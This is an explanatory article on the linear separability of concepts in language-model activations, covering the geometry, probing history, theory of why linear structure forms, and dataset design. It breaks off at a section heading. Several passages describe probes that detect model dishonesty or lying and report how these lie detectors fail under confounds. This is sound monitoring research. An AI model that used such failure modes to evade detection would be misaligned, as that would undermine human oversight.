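# Linear Separability of Concepts in Neural Network Activations

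## Activations, concepts and separating hyperplanes

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. A concept, such as "this sentence is in French", is linearly separable at some point inside the network when one flat boundary puts the activations of all inputs that have the concept on one side and the activations of all inputs that lack it on the other. Researchers look for such boundaries because they take little compute to find and are easy to use. A boundary gives a detector for the concept, and the direction across it gives a possible way to change the network's behaviour. Boundaries are hard to interpret, because they show only that the concept correlates with some pattern in the activations, not whether the network uses that pattern to compute its output.

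### From text to vectors

Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then modifies these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately.

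*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as having one vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every attention layer and MLP takes its input from this vector through a linear map and adds its output to the vector. After the last layer, another linear map turns the vector into scores for the next token. The activation at a given layer and position is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs added up to that point. Its dimension d is the same at every layer and ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

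A 20-token sentence yields 1,920 such vectors in a 96-layer model, so an investigator has to choose which to study. The last token is a common choice because, in a model that processes text from left to right, its vector can reflect the whole sentence. The individual numbers in a vector matter less than one might expect. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same.

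The concept is defined outside the network, by a rule that people or a dataset's builders use to label each input "present" or "absent". Giving each input's activation the same label produces two sets of points in d-dimensional space.

### When a flat boundary exists

A vector w and a number b give each activation h the score w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The activations with score zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat set of dimension d − 1 in d dimensions. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and changing b shifts the hyperplane along w. Dividing the score by the length of w gives the distance from h to the hyperplane, with a sign that shows which side h is on. Two sets of activations are linearly separable if some w and b give every member of one set a positive score and every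 member of the other a negative score.

Two finite sets of points are linearly separable if and only if their convex hulls do not intersect. The convex hull of a finite set consists of all weighted averages of its points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

If a hyperplane separates two sets of points, their convex hulls are disjoint. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so if every point in one set scores above zero, its whole hull does too, and likewise the other set's hull lies entirely below zero. For the converse, *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) takes the closest pair of points, one from each hull, and draws the hyperplane that bisects the segment between them at right angles. If either hull reached that hyperplane,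 moving that hull's point a small step towards the point of contact would give a closer pair, which is a contradiction.

The standard example of two classes that no line can separate is the "exclusive or" (XOR) arrangement, in which (0,1) and (1,0) are in the class "present" and (0,0) and (1,1) are in the class "absent". Each class's convex hull is a diagonal of the unit square, and the diagonals cross at (½,½). The same result follows from algebra. For the "present" points, a separating line would need w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. For the "absent" points, it would need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, contradicting the first sum.

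Adding a single non-linear unit makes these points separable. Give each point (x, y) a third coordinate z = max(0, x + y − 1), the kind of function that one neuron in a network computes. It is 1 at (1,1) and 0 at the other three points, so the score x + y − 2z − ½ is +½ for both "present" points and −½ for both "absent" ones. Rotating, stretching or shifting the square cannot make them separable. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that affine maps (linear maps plus a shift) leave separability unchanged if they never merge two points. An affine map that does merge points can destroy separability but cannot create it, because any separating boundary after the map corresponds to one before it. So the free choice of rotation in the residual stream does not affect separability, and a network that makes an inseparable concept separable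 must use a non-linear step to do so.

### Measuring separation along a direction

Separability as defined is all or nothing, so one mislabelled example can make two separable sets inseparable. Researchers therefore mostly report graded measures, which they compute after projecting the activations onto a line. The projection of h onto a direction w is its coordinate along w, which equals w·h divided by the length of w. *Generalization of an Upper Bound on the Number of Nodes Needed* (2018) states a lemma that two finite sets are separable exactly when some one-dimensional projection separates them, so a line is enough, although choosing the right one is difficult.

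Six made-up activations in two dimensions show how the measures behave.

| Activation (x, y) | Concept | Score x | Score x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | present | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | present | 3 | 2 |
| (5, 1) | present | 5 | 4 |
| (−2, −2) | absent | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | absent | 0 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | absent | 2 | 1 |

The average "present" activation is (3, 0) and the average "absent" one is (0, 0). The mean-difference direction points from the "absent" average to the "present" one, so it runs along the x axis, and an activation's projection onto it is its x coordinate.

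Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of a threshold. Four of the six examples are correct with the threshold at x = 1.5, halfway between the means, and five are correct with it at x = 0.5. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random "present" example scores higher than a random "absent" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here, eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89.

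The discriminability index d′ measures the gap between the classes relative to their spread. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines it as the distance between the two projected means, divided by the square root of the average of the two variances. Along x the means are 3 apart and each variance is 8/3, so d′ = 3/√(8/3) ≈ 1.84.

The direction (1, −1) does far better. The scores x − y run from 2 to 4 for one class and from −1 to 1 for the other, so AUROC is 1, d′ doubles to about 3.67, and the line x − y = 1.5 separates the classes completely. The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. The mean-difference direction does not give this boundary because both classes are stretched along a diagonal, and the difference between their means does not depend on their spread.

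A high d′ does not guarantee separability either, since a single stray point can lie deep inside the other class and barely change the averages. Separability, in turn, does not guarantee that a linear formula can recover the labels exactly. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) gives an example with four one-dimensional activations, 1, 2, 3 and 4, labelled 0, 0, 1 and 1. A threshold at 2.5 separates the classes, but no formula of the form a·h + c returns the labels. The first two points force a and c to be zero, so the formula gives 0 for the third point instead of 1. In the learned representations measured in that paper, nearly every concept was highly separable but not exactly readable.

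### The first linear probes

The practice of fitting such boundaries inside a trained network goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations without changing the network. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error on held-out images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. The error fell almost steadily, rising only once, by one percentage point.

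No layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it, but the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion, printed once as a picture and once as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person looking at the two pages can use only the picture. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the information is missing.

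They also probed a simple network for handwritten digits before any training. Probe error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through layers of random weights, with the biggest drop at the first non-linear function. The architecture alone produces some separability, so an increase in separability from one layer to the next is weak evidence that the network has learned the concept.

### What the question leaves open

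"Is this concept linearly separable?" has no answer as it stands. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such a claim becomes testable only once it names a model M, a location l inside it, a feature f (their word for a concept) and a distribution D of inputs. Their definition also needs a loss function ℓ, which penalises wrong answers, and a tolerance ε. Write h(x) for the activation of input x at location l in model M, and y(x) for its correct label. The feature is linearly represented there if some W and b exist such that

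E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs x drawn from D. If ℓ counts 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side is one minus the accuracy. A tolerance of 0.05 then asks for a linear classifier that is right at least 95% of the time. Setting ε to zero gives, for a finite collection of inputs, the separability of the convex-hull test. D is usually much larger than the collection at hand, though, and perfect separation of a sample is only evidence about it.

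Each of the four choices can change the answer. For the location, Lee and colleagues report that sentiment in language models is easiest to separate in the middle layers and gets harder to separate towards the end, whereas separability in ResNet-50 improves steadily. For the concept, they cite experiments on a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes reached only 62–75% accuracy for "black stone or white stone" but 99% for "my stone or your stone". Testing only the first wording would have suggested that the model had no linear representation of the board. A result for one model also can't be assumed to hold for another with different training data or a different architecture.

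The clearest demonstration for the data comes from outside language models. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, worked with the raw pixels of 70,000 small images of digits and asked a solver whether any w and b satisfy all the required inequalities at once, a method that can also prove that none do. Among the 60,000 training images, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are separable; the failures include 3 against 8 and 4 against 9. Among the 10,000 test images, all 45 pairs are. The test images are not easier in kind. There are fewer of them, and adding points can only enlarge a convex hull, so separability can be lost as data grows but never gained. (With few enough examples in enough dimensions, even random labels become separable.)

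Whether a concept is linearly separable also depends on what it is contrasted with. Hajnal found that, in the training images, the digit 0 is linearly separable from each of the other nine digits individually, but no single hyperplane separates it from all nine together.

### Formed or used, some or all

Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation from representation use, and this distinction matters more than any of the four choices. The inequality above concerns formation, which is whether the step from input to activation has made the feature linearly decodable. Use concerns the step from activation to output, and by their definition a model uses a linear representation if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's behavior. A probe tests only formation. Activations might separate long sentences from short ones perfectly even though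 nothing later in the network depends on length, and only an intervention could reveal that lack of dependence.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) further divides the formation side into two questions, whether features are linearly embedded in the activations and whether a linear decoder can recover them. A separating hyperplane is evidence about the second.

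The broader linear representation hypothesis, in its popular form, holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, that "some or many" of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a strong one, that "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, but wrote in a later review of the essay that a better title would have called the strong version plainly wrong. Known counterexamples to the strong version include days of the week arranged in a circle.

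The weak version has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. If a feature isn't linear, a defender can say it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that linearity is best assessed for one feature at a time, in one model, at one location, on stated data. That seems right, but much of the literature doesn't meet this standard. A paper that cites "the" hypothesis to justify its linear method relies on evidence about other features and other layers, and still has to show that its own concept is separable at the location it studies.

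## Why training makes many concepts linearly separable

The transformer's architecture, the task of predicting the next token, and the training text give reasons to expect linear separability more for some concepts and layers than for others. None of these reasons applies to every concept or every layer.

### Linear maps between layers

The parts of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps, after a rescaling step called normalisation. A neuron in an MLP, for example, takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries before applying its non-linear function, and a linear probe computes the same kind of sum. A single neuron in the next layer can therefore detect a concept that lies along one direction, whereas the network has to combine several neurons to detect a concept that has the XOR arrangement.

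Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn this into a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. If a later component recovers a concept as w·h, with the same w in every context, then changing h at right angles to w does not change the result. The information the component uses therefore lies along the same direction in every context. However, the theorem assumes that some component recovers the concept this way, which is much of what one would like to prove.

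They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20% (guessing would give about 1%). This could not happen with a linear output layer, because that layer would itself be a linear classifier with 95% accuracy. With some other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a model with a non-linear output layer can make the answer linearly separable but doesn't have to.

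### Training at the output layer

The standard formula for a language model's output gives a boundary directly. Write h(x) for the final-layer activation on context x, and u(y) for the vector that the output layer holds for token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h(x)·u(y)), so

log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = h(x)·(u(king) − u(queen)).

The contexts in which "king" is more likely than "queen" therefore lie on one side of a hyperplane, even in an untrained model. This does not guarantee a single boundary for the broader concept "male rather than female", because the hyperplane for "man" and "woman" might be different.

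Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) call a concept linear when the difference vectors of all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector v. The log-odds for every pair then change sign at the same hyperplane, h(x)·v = 0. This definition works only for concepts that pairs of single tokens can express (*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2025), so it does not cover truthfulness.

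Park and colleagues also wanted unrelated concepts to be at right angles, but the model's outputs do not determine angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an invertible matrix can transform all the token vectors, and a matching one all the activations, without changing any product h(x)·u(y). Park and colleagues therefore chose a way of measuring angles, the "causal inner product", that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. But the right angles they observed are weak evidence about the model. Lee and colleagues cite later work in which even random concepts were nearly perpendicular, as is usual in high dimensions.

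None of this explains why training would make the difference vectors parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes two mechanisms. In its model, each token is a combination of binary concepts ("king" is royal and male), and each context determines some concepts and leaves others open.

Suppose the model has learned that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of the male word to the female word are the same number r, for both rulers and commoners. Then h(x)·(u(king) − u(queen)) and h(x)·(u(man) − u(woman)) both equal log r in these contexts, so the two difference vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to every such h(x). The condition holds when the concepts are statistically independent, which is a strong assumption for real text.

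The other mechanism does not need equal odds. In a context that settles gender, the probability of the wrong word should be zero, and the formula approaches zero only as the difference vector grows without limit. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent (the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce error) gradually turns this growing vector towards the direction that separates "male" from "female" contexts with the widest margin, and its starting direction matters less and less. Since "king" − "queen" and "man" − "woman" are trained on the same contexts, the angle between them approaches zero. The proof covers only this simplified part of training, but linear directions also emerged in simulations where the dependencies between concepts were random.

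Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is a by-product of learning conditional probabilities and does not depend on the architecture, whereas Saurez and colleagues attribute it to the architecture. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the model that Jiang and colleagues analyse multiplies h(x) by u(y) and so already has a linear output layer.

### Alignment that stops short of parallel

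In practice the directions rarely become exactly parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow the alignment during training. In their example the inputs are squares and circles, coloured red or blue. The mean difference between squares and circles gives one shape direction among red items and another among blue ones, and α is the cosine of the angle between them. For a two-layer network without non-linear functions, they prove that α ends at

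α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ measures how strongly the inputs encode the XOR grouping (red squares and blue circles against the rest), relative to how strongly they encode shape, and ν_y is the same ratio for the training targets. If the targets encode shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α reaches 1. If both ratios are 0.25, α stops at 0.6.

A low α makes a boundary fitted in one context less accurate in another. By their approximate formula, if blue squares and blue circles are four standard deviations apart, a boundary fitted on red shapes misclassifies about 2% of the blue ones when α is 1 and about 16% when α is 0.5.

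Yang and colleagues also prove that alignment improves with depth in linear networks, and that applying either of two common non-linear functions weakens it. They found signs of this weakening in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. This is compatible with the result that only a non-linear step can make an inseparable concept separable. A concept can be separable along quite different directions among red items and among blue items, so the same step can increase separability within each group while reducing the alignment between groups.

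### The puzzle of the middle layers

The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues apply only to the final layer, where h(x) is the vector that the output layer multiplies directly. An activation from a middle layer still passes through many non-linear steps, so the output formula does not directly constrain its structure.

The gap is awkward because linear methods also handle many other concepts besides sentiment best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues review one study of hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and several other concepts in which probing and steering were most effective at layer 15 of 28. The non-linear codes in their survey come most often from the last layer, where codes should be linear according to the theory.

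*Where meaning lives* (2026) reports a similar pattern for psycholinguistic features of words. In every model tested, linear probes rarely worked best on the final layers. The paper proposes that training shapes the last layers to predict tokens, which may make other information harder to read linearly without destroying it. This plausibly explains the decline near the output, since the last layer only needs to make linear whatever distinguishes one next token from another. It doesn't explain why the middle layers made the concepts linear. The architectural argument also applies to the middle layers, where attention and MLPs read through matrices too, but only for concepts that some component reads directly. Lee and colleagues list the question as an open problem.

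### How a boundary for truth can arise

Truth is a useful test case because probes separate true from false statements inside several language models even though no pair of tokens expresses the distinction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues built a transformer small enough for them to trace how a linear boundary between true and false statements forms (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025).

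One explanation starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that can tell whether the last statement was true can predict the next one better. There is some indirect evidence for the hypothesis from a corpus of news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as independence would predict. This evidence is indirect because the label marks an event that the article presents as not having happened, rather than a false claim by the article.

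Each example in the artificial data has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Churchill British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check whether the first attribute is correct and adjust its confidence in the second. With many possible attributes, this reduces prediction error by up to 1 bit per example at ρ = 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

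The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages the tokens so far after multiplying them by a learned matrix W. Every token has one coordinate of its own as an input (e) and another as a possible prediction (u). Write g(x) for the correct attribute of subject x, and g⁻¹(y) for the subject to which attribute y belongs. After training, a subject and the attribute that follows it together contribute

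W(e_x + e_y) = −α₁e_x + α₂e_{g⁻¹(y)} + β₁u_{g(x)} − β₂u_y,

where α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are positive strengths. For "France Paris", the input terms are minus France plus France, and the prediction terms are plus Paris minus Paris, so they cancel wholly or in part. For "France Rome", they are minus France plus Italy, and plus Paris minus Rome, and nothing cancels. True pairs therefore leave a shorter vector. The difference in squared length is 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

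A difference in length alone does not make true and false activations linearly separable. Before normalisation, each activation is the sum of one vector that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. The activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". This means the true pair and the false pair have the same midpoint, so the convex hulls of the true and false activations intersect and no hyperplane can separate them.

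Normalisation makes the difference linear by dividing each vector by its length. Suppose all four strengths are 1 and W's other terms cancel. At the attribute's position, the vector contains a 1 for the token itself, a 1 for its position in the sequence, and half of the sum above. Its squared length is 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length changes the position coordinate from 1 in both cases to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for every false pair, so a threshold of 0.65 on this coordinate separates them. The rescaling also helps prediction because it enlarges the shorter vectors more, which makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true pair.

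When Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, learning had two phases. Within 1,000 batches the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct attribute even after a false pair. The linear boundary appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model's predictions became less confident after false pairs. Probes succeeded only on activations taken after the normalisation step. At ρ = 1, where the training data contains no false pairs and tracking truth does not improve prediction, the boundary never formed in this model. Small transformers with MLPs, trained on simple factual sentences, went through the same two phases.

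The evidence from large models is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer to a factual statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones, which fits the co-occurrence hypothesis. Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training. From step 1,000 to step 20,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from about 1% to 66%, while the AUROC of a probe for the truth of the preceding context rose from 0.47 to 0.75. By the end of training, they had reached 88% and 0.83. Memorisation was ahead of truth encoding at first, but the two phases overlapped heavily. They found no evidence that normalisation causes the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal instead builds up gradually over many layers. Their small model demonstrates one way truth can become separable, but the mechanism in Pythia is apparently different, though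 the incentive to track truth may be the same.

### Room for many concepts at once

A language model needs far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The usual explanation for how this works is superposition, in which the model gives concepts slightly overlapping directions and relies on only a few being active at a time. Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions this takes, which depends on whether the concepts are read out linearly.

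In linear storage, an activation is a sum h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, aᵢ is its direction, and at most k of the m strengths are non-zero. Linear reading recovers each zᵢ, to within a small error, as the dot product bᵢ·h with some probe vector bᵢ. That product is the sum of the wanted term, zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ), and an interference term, zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), for every other active feature j.

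Random directions keep the interference small because their overlaps in d dimensions are typically around 1/√d. Up to k overlaps can add up in one reading, so each has to be about k times smaller than the permitted error, and shrinking overlaps by a factor of k takes k² times as many dimensions. This gives the first of their two bounds, that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear reading. They also prove that at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions are necessary, up to a constant, so no other choice of directions does much better. This lower bound also holds when features are simply present or absent and the linear reading only has to put them on the correct side of a threshold, as with a separating hyperplane.

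A non-linear reader can search for the sparsest combination of features that would produce h. An older result from compressed sensing shows that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for this search. The table shows how the number of dimensions needed grows when k doubles, for a million features. The formulas leave out unknown constants, so only the ratios are meaningful.

| Reading method | Formula | k = 10 | k = 20 | Ratio |
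|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | k ln(m/k) | 115 | 216 | 1.9 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² ln m | 1,382 | 5,526 | 4.0 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 500 | 1,445 | 2.9 |

Doubling the number of active features nearly doubles the number of dimensions needed for non-linear reading, and multiplies the number needed for linear reading by about three to four. Doubling the total number of features from one million to two million adds only about 5% to k² ln m. Linear reading of an enormous number of concepts is therefore feasible, provided that few are active at once. If a passage involves many concepts, a model with too few dimensions could store some of them linearly, but they would not be linearly separable.

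The bounds describe what is possible if concepts are stored linearly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) tested that assumption with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger dictionaries, as the paper's theory of linear storage predicts.

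Garg and colleagues also show that a feature can be stored along one direction and read along another. Suppose "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly because it gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while the probe (1, 0) gives 1 for both. A feature's probe needs to be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features.

### Frequency in the training text

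If dimensions are scarce, one might expect a model to represent common concepts most linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern for a different kind of linearity, which concerns linear maps between activations rather than boundaries between classes. They studied 24 factual relations, such as country to capital, and tested whether a single matrix and shift for each relation could turn the subject's middle-layer activation into the final activation from which the model predicts the object.

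They scored each map by using it to edit the subject's activation and counting how often the model's answer changed to the intended object. Across relations, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together in the training text. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average scores exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training they could follow, it made little difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late.

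The quality of the linear maps can also be used to estimate how often an object appeared in the training text. A regression model using this quality came within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, far better than when it used the language model's probabilities and accuracy.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map for that relation scored only 44%, and the pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model evidently knows these facts in a form that one linear map does not capture. Some rarer relations did have good linear maps. The results are also correlational, since Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data to test whether frequency causes linearity. The results give a reason to doubt that a linear method will work for a concept that is rare in the training text, but it is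 untested whether the same thresholds apply to separating hyperplanes.

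## Choosing the examples and fitting the hyperplane

To find a boundary for a concept, an investigator defines the concept, writes examples that have it and examples that lack it, sets some aside for validation and testing, chooses a layer and token position, and fits w and b to the activations there. Fitting is easy, but the method will use any difference between the two sets of activations, even one unrelated to the concept, so most of the care goes into the examples.

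### Defining the concept and matching the examples

A usable definition separates the concept from similar ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) defines a true statement as one that is factually correct, and distinguishes truth from honesty and obedience. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model writes that Paris is in Egypt, the model has obeyed but the statement is false. Some definitions also depend on what the model can do. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for dishonesty. To avoid counting honest mistakes as lies, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt pushed it towards a wrong answer.

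The positive and negative examples should differ in the concept and little else. Marks and Tegmark's city statements all have the form "The city of Baghdad is in China", and each city appears once with its own country and once with a randomly drawn one. They drew these countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true statements. China has many large cities, so if they had drawn countries evenly, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have scored well from the last word alone.

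Some confounds remain after this kind of matching. For example, true statements about cities tend to be more predictable than false ones. The log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave a city statement correlated at 0.85 with its truth. In the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation was −0.63, because pairing a city with its actual country now makes the statement false. Training on both sets together makes predictability a poor guide to the label.

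Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that including negated statements in the training data does not remove the confound between truth and following instructions. They tested a probe trained on plain and negated statements on answers to questions like "What is 7+6?", which came with an instruction to use square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. The AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B was 0.105, so the probe ranked a wrong answer that followed the instruction above a right answer that broke it about 90% of the time. They then trained a new probe on similar data plus a third topic and, more importantly, questions for which the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. Its AUROC on the same test was 1. They had designed the new data with this test in mind, so the perfect score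 is unsurprising, and other confounds may remain.

### How many examples a probe needs

Real labelled conversations are scarce for many concepts, so researchers often use a language model to generate synthetic ones. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measures how many synthetic conversations a probe on Gemma-3-27B needs for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. In most of the test data for harmfulness, and all of it for instruction-following, each prompt appears with one reply from each class, so a probe can't tell the classes apart by topic.

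Four language models each wrote 600 conversations per concept, using a prompt that described every kind of conversation in the test data. Checkervarty then trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations. The table shows how much performance dropped when the training set was cut from 590 examples to 80, as a range across the four models that wrote the conversations. The half-gain size, estimated from a fitted curve, is the number of examples a probe needs to reach half of its eventual improvement.

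| Concept | AUROC lost, 590 to 80 examples | Half-gain size, same kind as test | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Improvement kept without the test's own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.007–0.024 | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.013–0.055 | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Instruction followed | 0.076–0.208 | 11 | 117 | 67% |

Probes for high stakes and harm lose little AUROC, while those for instruction-following lose a lot. In the worst case, AUROC fell from 0.932 to 0.724. On real conversations, the loss for instruction-following was similar, with AUROC 0.18 lower at 80 examples than at 300.

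Instruction-following needs more examples than the other concepts mainly because training on one kind of conversation helps less with another. Examples of unjustified refusals do little to help a probe detect replies that contradict a document the user supplied, whereas high-stakes medical notes do help with high-stakes chats. Within one kind of conversation, instruction-following is not much harder to learn. When the training and test examples are of the same kind, it needs about 11 examples to make half the gain, against 7 for the other concepts. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in the number of examples needed for half the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the weaker transfer between kinds, or 66% when the examples are real.

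The test data had six kinds of conversation for instruction-following and four for each of the other concepts, but this difference does not seem to explain the result. The four high-stakes kinds also differ from one another, and their mean-difference directions are about as close to perpendicular as those of the instruction kinds, yet one high-stakes kind can still replace another in the training data. Perpendicular mean differences therefore do not imply that a boundary fitted on one kind will fail on another.

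Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning. Train a probe on each kind, test it on the other kinds, and call the typical AUROC T. With K kinds, the whole set then needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as one kind alone. Six kinds with T = 0.8 need three times as many, and six kinds with T = 1 need no more than one kind does. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and 8 of 13 with generated ones. Three concepts are thin evidence for predicting a fourth, but the transfer test is cheap enough to run on any new concept.

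Sometimes only positives are scarce, for example if a model rarely lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared training on 1 to 10 positives plus all available negatives with training on equal numbers of each. The extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 for spam, with 1,750 negatives, and by 0.055 for dishonesty, with 340. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives raised it very little. The linear probes gave each class the same total weight, so with five positives and 1,750 negatives, an error on a positive counted 350 times as much as an error on a negative. The extra negatives may help because they show how activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept, which a handful of positives can't show.

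Doubling the positive examples with spam written by a language model also helped, about as much as doubling them with real spam. Increasing them ten- or twentyfold this way worked less well, apparently because the probes fitted the language model's style.

### Splitting the data

Researchers usually split the examples into a training set for fitting w and b, a validation set for choosing the layer, token position and other settings, and a test set for the final score. The test set can't be used for any of these choices, because the highest score among many options is partly luck. If classifiers for 80 layers guessed randomly and independently on 100 validation examples, the best would score about 62% by chance. Real layers resemble one another, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

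A random split gives unreliable accuracy when the examples include near-copies. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset in which every example comes in two versions with opposite labels. A random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set, where the probe gives it the first version's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with a random split, far below chance, and 0.56 when both versions were kept in the same set. Separating the versions also makes the ranking of layers useless.

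Near-copies with the same label cause the opposite error. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), some short or templated responses produced identical averaged activations, so a probe could score well by matching a test vector to its duplicate in the training set.

The remedy for both problems is to split the data by group, keeping all examples from one source question, template or document together. Checkervarty, for instance, allowed no opening user message to appear in both the validation and test data. Splitting without groups does not always cause leakage. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for corrupted reasoning, grouped and ordinary splits gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other in all five models. But grouping takes almost no extra effort, and the only way to find out whether it was needed is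 to try it.

Preprocessing can also leak information from the validation and test sets into the fit. Many researchers rescale each coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one before fitting. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) avoids this leak by computing the means and standard deviations from the training examples alone, then reusing them unchanged on the validation and test sets.

### Choosing the token position and layer

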